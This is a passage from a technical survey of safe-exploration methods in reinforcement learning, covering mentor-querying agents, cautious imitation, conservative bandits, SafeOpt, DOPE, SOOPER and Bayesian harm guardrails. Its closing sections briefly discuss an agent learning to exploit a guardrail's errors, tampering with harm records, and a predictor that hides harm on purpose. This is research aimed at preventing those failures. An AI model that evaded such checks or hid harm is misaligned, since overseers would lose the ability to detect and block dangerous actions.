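where the constant $\eta$ sets how readily it asks. The sum over $k$ keeps this probability up for $m$ steps after a stretch of that length looked informative, so the mentor has a chance to complete the whole stretch.

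The prior has finite entropy, so Mentee can learn only a finite amount. If the probability of asking kept returning to some fixed level above zero, Mentee would gain unlimited information. The probability therefore goes to zero, and Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy and its own become accurate. In the limit, Mentee's value is at least the mentor's from wherever Mentee has ended up. The theorem doesn't require the mentor to be good at the task, but it doesn't say how quickly this happens.

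Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per step. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise walked at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It let the mentor act on 6.7% of the steps. The comparison favors Mentee, since only it had a mentor who knew where the traps were, but it shows that an aimless mentor who doesn't know where the rewards are can be enough.

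Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it chooses its own actions, it averages over its beliefs, and it can still fall into a trap if it generalizes badly.

### Taking only actions that the advisor might take

Kosoy closes this gap by letting the agent treat the advisor's behavior as evidence of safety. Her agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both an MDP and an advisor. The advisor must be "ε-sane", which means that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with a probability above ε.

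The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling. The agent takes the best action under its sampled hypothesis only if the advisor might also take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise it delegates the step to the advisor. The agent discards any hypothesis whose posterior probability falls below a threshold, because a very improbable hypothesis could otherwise force it to delegate forever.

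In Kosoy's two-state example, where one of two actions leads to a trap, the agent needs to delegate only once. A sane advisor always plays $b$ if $a$ is fatal, and $a$ if $b$ is fatal. The two hypotheses predict different advisor actions, so the agent delegates. Once it has seen the advisor play $a$, it rules out the world where $a$ is fatal and plays $a$ itself from then on. Its regret is zero, which no agent could guarantee without an advisor.

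Kosoy measures regret against the policy that is optimal from the start, so an early disaster counts in full. Total regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $H^{1/4}$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the horizon. Always delegating would not achieve this regret rate. For example, in a bandit, where every arm is safe, an advisor who picks arms at random is sane but has linear regret.

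The regret bound has large constants. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and fairly minor non-fatal mistakes, it is informative only for horizons above about 65 million steps, even if its one unspecified constant is 1. The agent must also be able to list its hypotheses, and the bound grows as $N^{3/2}$ in the number of hypotheses $N$.

### Acting only where the models agree

An agent can also give up on rewards and try to act as the helper would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies pessimism to action probabilities. The imitator has a posterior over models of the helper. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually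 add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the helper to act.

Suppose there are three models of how a foreman behaves at a junction.

| Model | Posterior | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

With α = 0.2, the imitator keeps models 1 and 2, since 0.3 is above 0.2 × 0.9, and drops model 3, since 0.1 is below 0.2 × 1. It goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.05, it also keeps model 3, so it goes left with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.6.

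If the true model is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. In the first case, no action becomes more than 1.2 times as probable, even including the steps on which the imitator asks the demonstrator. For example, if model 1 is true, the foreman turns right 30% of the time. The imitator turns right on its own 30% of the time and asks the foreman 20% of the time, so the total probability of a right turn is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 36%. An action the foreman never takes still has a probability of zero.

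These factors multiply from step to step, so the imitator needs to query the demonstrator less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected cube of the query probability goes to zero. They also give an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been improbable if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. The demonstrator's policy may be stochastic and may depend on the whole history, but it must belong to a countable class given to the imitator.

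Unlike Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem, this theorem covers events in which an observer gradually becomes sure that the agent's choices don't follow the mentor's pattern. The imitation paper tests such a case with an imitator that recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. A client quits once the recommendations are 100 times more probable under some other set of preferences. There were 531,441 possible demonstrators. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the demonstrator about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the requests, and no client quit.

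Several earlier experiments tested imitators that ask for help, some of which do so when an ensemble of models disagrees. These experiments also reported few queries and limited losses, but Cohen and colleagues point out that all the experiments used environments that restart.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Average regret is a poor measure of safety. A robot that survives each step with probability 0.9999 loses only 0.0001 per step compared with a perfect one, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore defined the payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ as the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $y_t$ on input $x_t$, and multiplied the payoffs. Regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run and the agent's:

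$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

This total must go to zero as $T$ grows, which is much stricter than requiring sublinear regret. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only what the mentor would do on the inputs where it asks.

To generalize at all, it needs some link between inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor did on a similar input $x'$ is nearly as safe on $x$:

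$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le \ell\,\|x-x'\|$$

for some constant $\ell$. They call this local generalization. Their impossibility result for agents that ask ever more rarely holds even under this assumption, and even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe: the worst-case regret still goes to 1. The proof builds a problem with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

1. Divide the range into $f$ equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe.
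2. The other action is equally safe at the section's edges. Its payoff falls toward the middle as fast as local generalization allows, to a low of $1-\ell/(2f)$.
3. A query in one section reveals nothing about the others. If $f$ is much larger than the number of queries, the agent has to guess in most sections.
4. If $f$ is also much smaller than $T$, the small risks from wrong guesses add up to near-certain catastrophe.

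With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and $\ell=1$, at least 9,000 sections have no query, so the agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. The choice of $f$ matters because with a million sections, each error would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving.

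The mentor in this construction follows a rule with 10,000 arbitrary parts. If the mentor's policy comes from a simpler class, both the regret and the query rate can go to zero. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions to those inputs. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1. A finite VC dimension is enough for regret and the query rate to go to zero if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the class must meet the stricter condition of having a finite Littlestone dimension.

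The algorithm combines two safeguards. A standard learning method called Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes. It gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor, and proposes an action. To limit how bad any one mistake can be, the agent then checks whether it has seen the mentor take that action on a nearby input, and asks the mentor if it hasn't.

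For inputs with $n$ dimensions, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithms and problem-dependent factors. Ignoring those factors, an agent with one-dimensional inputs would ask the mentor for help on 10% of a million steps, and its chance of survival would be 0.01 below the mentor's. With ten dimensions, it would ask on 72% of the steps and the gap could be 0.52. The result is also less useful when the mentor is less safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody is almost always safe at a task, it may be better not to automate the task.

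### Irreversible worlds where no state repeats

A delivery robot has to deliver parcels as well as survive. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to MDPs with rewards, infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Kosoy assumes finitely many states, so an agent can eventually ask about each one, but a real robot rarely sees exactly the same state twice.

The extension relies on the agent never observing the payoffs. The agent's behavior therefore doesn't depend on them, so the same run is safe under every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses payoffs that represent transition probabilities. It then splits the agent's regret into the loss from visiting different states than the mentor and the loss from acting differently in a given state, and shows that both are small.

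Under the same conditions on the mentor's policy as before, the number of queries is sublinear and regret is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow separate paths, so if the agent falls into a trap, its regret reflects everything the mentor goes on to earn. Again ignoring constants, the average regret per step over a million steps is about 0.03 in one dimension ($n = 1$) and 0.53 in ten. The paper describes this as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

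Much then depends on how similarity is measured. A spot of 3 mm on an X-ray and one of 3.1 mm usually carry much the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalization would fail for any encoding that treats size as one smooth scale. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know the encoding, only how to tell how far its present state is from earlier ones. That requirement is weaker, but it can still be hard to meet. If a wet floor looks dry to a robot's camera, it will seem similar to many safe floors, and the robot will drive onto it without asking the mentor.

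### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor for every deployed system may be impractical. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent has no mentor. It can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it already has, for a reward of at most 1 and the risk of an unlimited loss. The reward for committing is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar input, and changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance between inputs. The agent learns nothing when it abstains.

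Their theorem shows that careless first steps can have infinite expected regret, and its proof is short. If the reward for committing is $1-\ell\|x\|$, an agent that commits on the first round, whatever the input, has an expected regret of at least $\ell\,\mathbb E\|x\|-1$. This is infinite when the average distance $\mathbb E\|x\|$ is infinite, for example when an input lies beyond distance $R$ with probability $1/R$ for every $R\ge 1$.

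A companion theorem shows that caution can fail too, because a safe default doesn't solve the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Suppose that over a run of $T$ rounds all inputs lie at distance $T$, and a coin toss decides whether committing always gives a reward of 1 or always gives $1-\ell T$. The agent has no evidence about which until it commits. If it ever commits, it has a 50% chance of losing $\ell T-1$ on that round. If it never commits, it has a 50% chance of forgoing a total reward of $T$. With $\ell=1$ and $T=1{,}000$, the expected regret is about 500 either way.

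Between these extremes, some exploration is affordable. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and divide it into cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
2. If the input lies outside the region, abstain.
3. If it lies in a cube where the upper confidence bound on the reward for committing is below zero, abstain.
4. Otherwise commit, and update the cube's average.

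Inside the region, the agent assumes committing is worthwhile unless the evidence suggests otherwise. It can take this risk because the reward can't fall very far so close to the origin. For a million rounds and $\ell=1$, the worst possible loss is about 14 per commit.

If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\cdot P\big(\|x\|\ge\ln T\big),$$

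leaving out a factor for $\ell$ and the noise. The second term is the price of abstaining on everything outside the region. Both terms are sublinear, but the number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension $n$. An agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most $T$. With all constants equal to 1, the first term alone stays above that until $T$ reaches about 24 million for one dimension and about $10^{20}$ for two. The algorithm must also know $\ell$ and the noise level in advance. The result shows that safe learning without a mentor is possible in principle, and hardly more than that for an agent that sees through a camera.

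### Exploring on savings

A familiar option that earns a steady reward can also pay for experiments. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) traces this idea to a 2016 paper by Wu and colleagues on conservative bandits. The agent knows a baseline arm with reward $\mu_0$, and at every time $t$ its total expected reward must satisfy

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0 .$$

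An optimistic rule such as UCB1 proposes an arm. The agent plays that arm only if the total reward would stay above the limit even on a low estimate of the arm's reward. Otherwise it plays the baseline, and each baseline round adds to what *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) calls a "conservative budget".

With a baseline of 0.6 and α = 0.1, each baseline round adds 0.06 to the reward the agent can risk on exploration. Trying an unknown arm that might return 0 uses up 0.54, so the agent has to play the baseline nine times before each early trial. The 25 trials that would have corrected the lower-bound rule's mistake about arm B therefore take at most 250 rounds, including the baseline rounds. OTO could explore at once because its budget also counted future cautious rounds. A conservative bandit has to build up its allowance first, but this keeps it from ever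 falling far behind the baseline.

How strict the constraint is depends on what it applies to. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards the agent receives instead of their expected values. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every round to reach a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward, so surplus reward from earlier rounds can no longer offset a shortfall. An agent could never try a wholly unknown arm under that rule. It can still learn if rewards are a linear function of an action's features, because an action slightly different from the baseline yields nearly the same reward and provides new information.

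Savings protect only against losses of a known size. If the unknown arm might lose 100, the agent needs 1,676 baseline rounds before it can try the arm once, and if the loss has no limit, it can never try it. Liaw and Plaut observe that methods with a safe fallback generally need such a limit and a baseline that meets the constraint by a known margin.

### Situations the helper would never have reached

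The designs ask for quite different things. In the table, $H$ is again Kosoy's horizon, and the rates leave out constants and logarithms.

| Design | What the helper must provide | How often the agent relies on it | Comparison policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | actions that avoid disaster | probability goes to zero | mentor, from the agent's current position | matches or exceeds it in the limit |
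| Kosoy's agent | no fatal action in any state, sometimes the best one | $H^{1/4}$ times | optimal policy from the start | regret $H^{3/4}$ |
| Imitator | behavior worth copying | probability goes to zero | demonstrator acting throughout | limits the probability of events improbable under the demonstrator |
| Survival model (2024) | safe actions from a learnable class | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ times | mentor on the same inputs | survival gap $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ |
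| Irreversible MDPs (2025) | good actions from a learnable class | sublinear | mentor from the same start | regret $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Abstention | a reward of 0 for doing nothing | on unfamiliar inputs and those shown to be bad | better action for each input | regret $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$ plus the cost of distant inputs |
| Conservative bandit | a known, steady reward | whenever savings are too low | baseline at every moment | at least 1 − α of its total |

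Suppose the warehouse robot earns reward for stacking crates. The foreman often adds a crate to a stack, but he never builds a stack higher than five crates. The robot adds crates one at a time until there are twenty, and then asks for help. The foreman has never dealt with a stack of twenty and may well bring it down.

Kosoy's theorem rules this out by assuming a sane advisor, which is safe in every state, including states that only the agent would bring about. The 2024 survival model calculates the mentor's chance of surviving on the inputs the agent meets. If the foreman and the robot are equally likely to topple the stack, regret is zero, even if both are very likely to topple it. The 2025 result is stricter because it compares the robot with the foreman's own run, which contains no such stack, so a collapse counts against the robot.

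The imitator deals with the problem most directly. A stack of twenty is improbable when the foreman does all the work, and the theorem limits how probable it can become when the imitator takes over. But the imitator can't learn to stack better than the foreman. Mentee and Kosoy's agent can outperform their helpers, but to do so they may have to enter situations where the helpers have no experience.

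Fallbacks have the same weakness, because whether they are safe depends on the situation. Stopping, for example, is safe in an empty aisle but dangerous in the path of a forklift. Liaw and Plaut's model leaves this out because it draws each input independently, so the agent's actions don't affect the next one. In a bandit, too, the baseline arm's reward doesn't depend on what the agent did before. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that how to define the constraint is less obvious in an MDP, because exploration may leave the agent in a state where the baseline policy no longer gets its usual reward.

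Cohen and colleagues suggest that the helper could instead act like a parent. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child could break an arm but not their neck. Meanwhile, the child explores on its own and ideally grows up able to tell which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues think artificial agents may need a theory of parenting too.

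## Can an agent be pessimistic about danger and optimistic about reward?

An agent can be pessimistic about danger and optimistic about reward if its designer measures harm separately from reward. The agent can then use a high estimate of each, which leads it to explore where the reward might be high and avoid actions that might be harmful. Most pessimistic agents can't do this because they combine reward and danger in a single value and use a low estimate of it. They can therefore rate a route that might be slow as badly as one that might be deadly.

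Suppose the warehouse robot must keep the risk of a collision below 1%, and has a familiar route with a reward of 0.6 and two unfamiliar routes. On the first unfamiliar route, the reward could be from 0.2 to 0.9 and the collision risk is at most 0.5%. On the second, the reward could be from 0.5 to 1.0, but the collision risk could be as high as 20%. A robot that ranks routes by their lowest plausible reward stays on the familiar one, and a robot that ranks them by their highest takes the second unfamiliar route. A robot that estimates risk pessimistically and reward optimistically rules out the second unfamiliar route as too risky and tries the first, because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

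It is hard for the robot to know that the risk on a route it has never driven is at most 0.5%. If it knew nothing about either route, the highest plausible risk would be 100% for both, and it would face the "Heaven or Hell" problem again. Designs that separate reward from harm differ mainly in where they get this knowledge.

### How safety spreads from known points

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm that repeatedly picks a setting $x$ and observes a noisy value of an unknown function $f(x)$. It is meant to find the best setting without ever trying one whose true value is below a threshold $h$. SafeOpt infers which untried settings are safe from their similarity to settings it has already tried. One application is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a bad choice of electrodes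 can cause pain.

SafeOpt models $f$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby settings tend to have similar values. After each trial, Bayes' rule gives every setting a new mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. If all standard deviations start at 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, one trial reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 for a setting whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the value at the tried setting, but only to 0.995 if the correlation is 0.1. SafeOpt assumes that $f(x)$ lies in the band $\mu(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ sets the width of the band and is not the pessimism level.

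The algorithm also needs at least one setting that is safe from the start, and a known constant $L$ such that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $\ell(x)$ is the lower end of the band at a safe setting $x$, another setting $x'$ at distance $d(x,x')$ is safe whenever

$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h .$$

Suppose the robot is choosing its speed, and $f$ scores how well the load arrives. Let $h=0.3$, and suppose the score changes by at most 1 per m/s.

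1. After several trials at 1.0 m/s, the band there runs from 0.50 to 0.70. Even if the score is 0.50 and falls as fast as possible, it stays at 0.3 or above up to 1.2 m/s. The robot may therefore use any speed from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s.
2. SafeOpt considers two kinds of safe settings: those that could still be the best, and those that would enlarge the safe set if their score were at the top of the band. It tries the one with the widest band. Let this be 1.2 m/s, where the band runs from 0.35 to 0.85.
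3. After a few trials, the band at 1.2 m/s has narrowed to between 0.60 and 0.70. The score can't fall below 0.3 within another 0.3 m/s, so speeds up to 1.5 m/s are now safe to try.

Optimism about reward alone would not have expanded the safe set reliably. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with an algorithm that always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound on reward. On 100 random functions, this algorithm sometimes got stuck because it passed over poor settings at the edge of the safe set, and better ones lay beyond them. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average. An optimistic algorithm with no safety limit did better still, but it tried unsafe settings.

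Now suppose the load sways badly between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s, where the score is below 0.3, but travels smoothly at 3.0 m/s, where it is 0.9. SafeOpt never reaches 3.0 m/s. The score at 1.8 m/s is exactly 0.3, so at a slower speed $x$ it is at most $0.3+(1.8-x)$. Even if the robot knows the score at $x$ exactly, it can infer safety only for speeds within $1.8-x$ of $x$, and none of these is above 1.8 m/s. The inference must hold for every speed within that distance, so it can never extend past a strip of unsafe settings.

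The SafeOpt theorem guarantees only that, with high probability, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best setting reachable from the starting set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets the same goal. The guarantee would hold for the robot in the example even though it would permanently drive at half the best speed, unless someone who knew that 3.0 m/s was safe had added it to the starting set.

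The constant $L$ is hard to know in practice. If the score can really change by 3 per m/s, the first step in the example would already have allowed unsafe speeds. Sui and colleagues mention that one can do without $L$ by accepting a setting when its own band lies above $h$, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants work this way. Safety then depends entirely on the width of the band. The original theorem uses

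$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how irregular $f$ can be, $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ trials can reveal about it, and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. At trial 100, with $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, the band extends at least 363 standard deviations either way. An ordinary 95% band extends about two. A designer who uses a narrower band to make progress gives up the proof.

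SafeOpt uses one function to measure both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the algorithm to robots with separate safety functions, so that a fast controller can score well on performance and still fail on safety. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) argues that SafeOpt is still inefficient because it enlarges the safe set in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. The paper's alternative expands the set only where the best setting might still be.

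### Learning within a cost limit

SafeOpt is designed for problems where one choice doesn't change the situation in which the next is made. In a sequential task, a harmless action can lead to a dangerous state, so the designer has to limit the harm of a whole policy. A constrained MDP does this by giving every step a cost as well as a reward. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most a limit $\bar C$.

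Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, apply the two high estimates to such problems when the transition probabilities are unknown. Let $b$ be the margin of error for the average cost and reward of a state-action pair, and $p$ the margin for its transition probabilities. Both shrink as visits to the pair accumulate. With episodes of $H$ steps, DOPE plans with

$$\text{cost}=\hat c+b+Hp,\qquad \text{reward}=\hat r+\frac{H}{\bar C-\bar C_b}\,(3b+Hp),$$

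where $\hat c$ and $\hat r$ are the averages in the data and $\bar C_b$ is the expected cost of a safe baseline policy that the agent knows from the start. The extra cost makes unfamiliar pairs look dangerous, which on its own would keep the agent away from them. The extra reward is larger, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar pairs as far as its cost limit permits. DOPE is also optimistic in a second way, since it plans with the most favorable transition probabilities that the data allow.

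At first, the margins are so wide that no policy meets the limit on paper, not even the baseline. DOPE therefore repeats the baseline for a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{(\bar C-\bar C_b)^2}$$

until it has enough data to confirm that the baseline is safe. After that, it can deviate. With a probability of at least $1-5\delta$, every policy it uses during learning is safe, and after $K$ episodes its regret is at most of order $SH^3\sqrt{AK}/(\bar C-\bar C_b)$, up to logarithms. A baseline with a cost close to the limit leaves little slack, which lengthens the first phase and raises the regret.

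In one test, a device plays streamed media and must limit its use of an expensive fast connection. The problem has 21 states, two actions and ten steps per episode, with a cost limit of 5 and a baseline cost of 1. Even for a problem this small, the formula without constants and logarithms gives about 550,000 baseline episodes. In simulations, DOPE started learning much sooner than an earlier safe algorithm that was optimistic only about rewards and kept choosing the baseline. A purely optimistic algorithm learned fastest but repeatedly exceeded the limit.

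"Safe" here means safe on average. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is an expected cost of 0.01 per episode, a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes meets the limit, though it is almost certain to crash within 1,000 episodes. An expected-cost limit suits wear, energy use and discomfort, but for fatal accidents the designer would have to divide the acceptable lifetime risk among all the episodes the robot will run.

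### When to switch to a policy known to be safe

DOPE keeps a separate count for every state-action pair, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm for continuous states. Like DOPE, SOOPER starts with a safe policy, called the policy prior, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. Unlike DOPE, it can switch to this policy in the middle of an episode.

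Before each action $a_t$, SOOPER adds up the discounted cost so far and a pessimistic estimate $Q_c$ of what is still to come if the agent takes $a_t$ and then follows the policy prior. It uses the policy prior instead of the proposed action if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)\ \ge\ d,$$

where $d$ is the safety budget. With $d=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, suppose the agent has accumulated a cost of 4 after 50 steps. If $Q_c$ is 8, the total is 8.8 and the agent may go ahead. If $Q_c$ is 12, the total is 11.3 and the policy prior takes over.

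This partly solves the problem of fallbacks that are safe only in some situations. $Q_c$ starts from the robot's current state, so a robot approaching a forklift has to switch to the fallback while braking still works.

Calculating the worst-case cost over all plausible world-models is intractable. SOOPER instead uses a single model and adds a penalty to the cost wherever that model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, the penalized cost is never lower than the worst case, and the agent then stays within its budget in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof requires a calibrated model, meaning the true dynamics lie within the model's error band for every state and action. The policy prior must also stay within the budget under every model plausible at the start.

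The penalty in the theorem is very large. It is about 8,200 times the model's uncertainty for $\gamma=0.99$, ten state dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a band of two standard deviations and costs of at most 1 per step. An uncertainty of 0.001 would count as a cost of 8 on a single step. The working version of SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in their tests, but the networks could still all be wrong in the same way about a wet floor.

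To improve on the policy prior, the agent practises in its learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the real robot would have to switch to the policy prior, and the agent receives a low estimate of what the prior would earn from there as its reward. The agent thus learns to avoid the switch if it can earn more by staying in control. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. As in SafeOpt, the bonus leads it to investigate some unpromising situations, because data from them may show that more policies are safe.

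After $N$ episodes, the regret compared with the best safe policy is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N,$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent could learn about the dynamics from its data. This is sublinear if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Several earlier methods first explored without regard to reward, so their guarantees covered only the final policy. This one also limits how badly the agent performs while it learns.

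Wendl and colleagues trained policy priors on five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, then let SOOPER continue learning with the true dynamics. Of the four methods tested, only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on every task, and its rewards roughly matched or exceeded those of any other method that complied. It also worked with a policy prior trained on 2 million recorded steps, and on a balancing task with camera images instead of exact positions. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five runs, its reward rose to about twice that of the policy prior, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

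This is good evidence that an agent can learn on real hardware without exceeding a cost budget. The budget again applies to average cost, and the simulated results are averages over 128 trajectories. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to guarantee with high probability that the agent avoids particular states, and how to learn in a single life without resets.

### A separate check on proposed actions

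A program separate from the learner can also provide caution by checking each proposed action and blocking it if the risk is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study what such a guardrail can guarantee when nobody knows the true probability of harm. They consider a set of competing theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the theories' predictions may hide a well-founded warning from a minority of them. The highest prediction is a safe upper bound, but with enough theories, at least one will always predict disaster. The guardrail therefore has to weigh each warning by the plausibility of the theory behind it.

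Suppose three theories make these predictions about an action:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 5% | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 60% | 0.012 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 1.7%. With a limit of 2%, a guardrail that uses this average would allow the action.

For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues use the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted risk. Here that is theory 3, which predicts a risk of 60%, so they block the action. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. Any theory with at least as large a product must then predict at least as much risk, so the guardrail can't underestimate the danger. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent because they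 depend on its actions.

For dependent observations, the guardrail selects theories by the same $\alpha$ rule as the imitator that acts only where its models agree, then uses the highest probability of harm among those theories as its risk estimate. With $\alpha=0.05$, it keeps theories 1 and 2 and estimates the risk at 5%. With $\alpha=0.01$, it also keeps theory 3, which raises the estimate to 60%. With $\alpha=0.1$, it keeps only theory 1 and estimates the risk at 0.1%, which is less cautious than the average.

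If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, the estimate is at least the true risk at every step, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The proof uses the martingale argument from the precedent theorem to show that the true theory stays in the set. (The same argument gives a simpler bound, the largest product divided by $\delta$ and by the prior of the true theory. For $\delta=0.05$ and a prior of 0.1, that comes to 240% in the example, which is useless.)

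Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten binary features, and its average reward depends on which of 1,024 possible reward rules is true. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards conflicts with staying safe. Episodes last at most 25 steps.

Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail for dependent data blocked almost everything when $\alpha$ was close to zero, which prevented deaths but left little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it allowed nearly everything and the agent often died. In between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged over the posterior. The guardrail for independent data was also very conservative. A 95% guarantee in this bandit would require $\alpha$ below 0.00005.

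The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the pessimistic guardrails to averaging when the prior is accurate. It also shows a weakness of checking each action separately. Even a guardrail with access to the true risks allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

A guardrail depends on its records of past harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are correct, no data can distinguish the two theories. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with them.

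Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. Nobody has shown how to keep the guardrail from being far too cautious, though a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might help. The posterior is hard to compute, and finding a cautious theory requires another search before each action. A complete theory of the world would be too large to use, so the bounds would have to work with partial ones. Someone must turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. A learned guardrail will make errors, which the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit.

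The research organisation LawZero addresses the last problem from another direction, by studying whether the guardrail's own predictor could become an agent that hides harm on purpose. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the predictor only to explain a fixed dataset, never rewarding it for the effects of its predictions, and recording most text as evidence that somebody made a claim instead of as fact. They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase this share. If the share were one in a million and training could increase it a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers are small but don't measure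 either in a trained system. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or agents built around the predictor. They also measure harm by the ideal posterior, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor can miss it and still count as safe.

### The need to say what counts as harm

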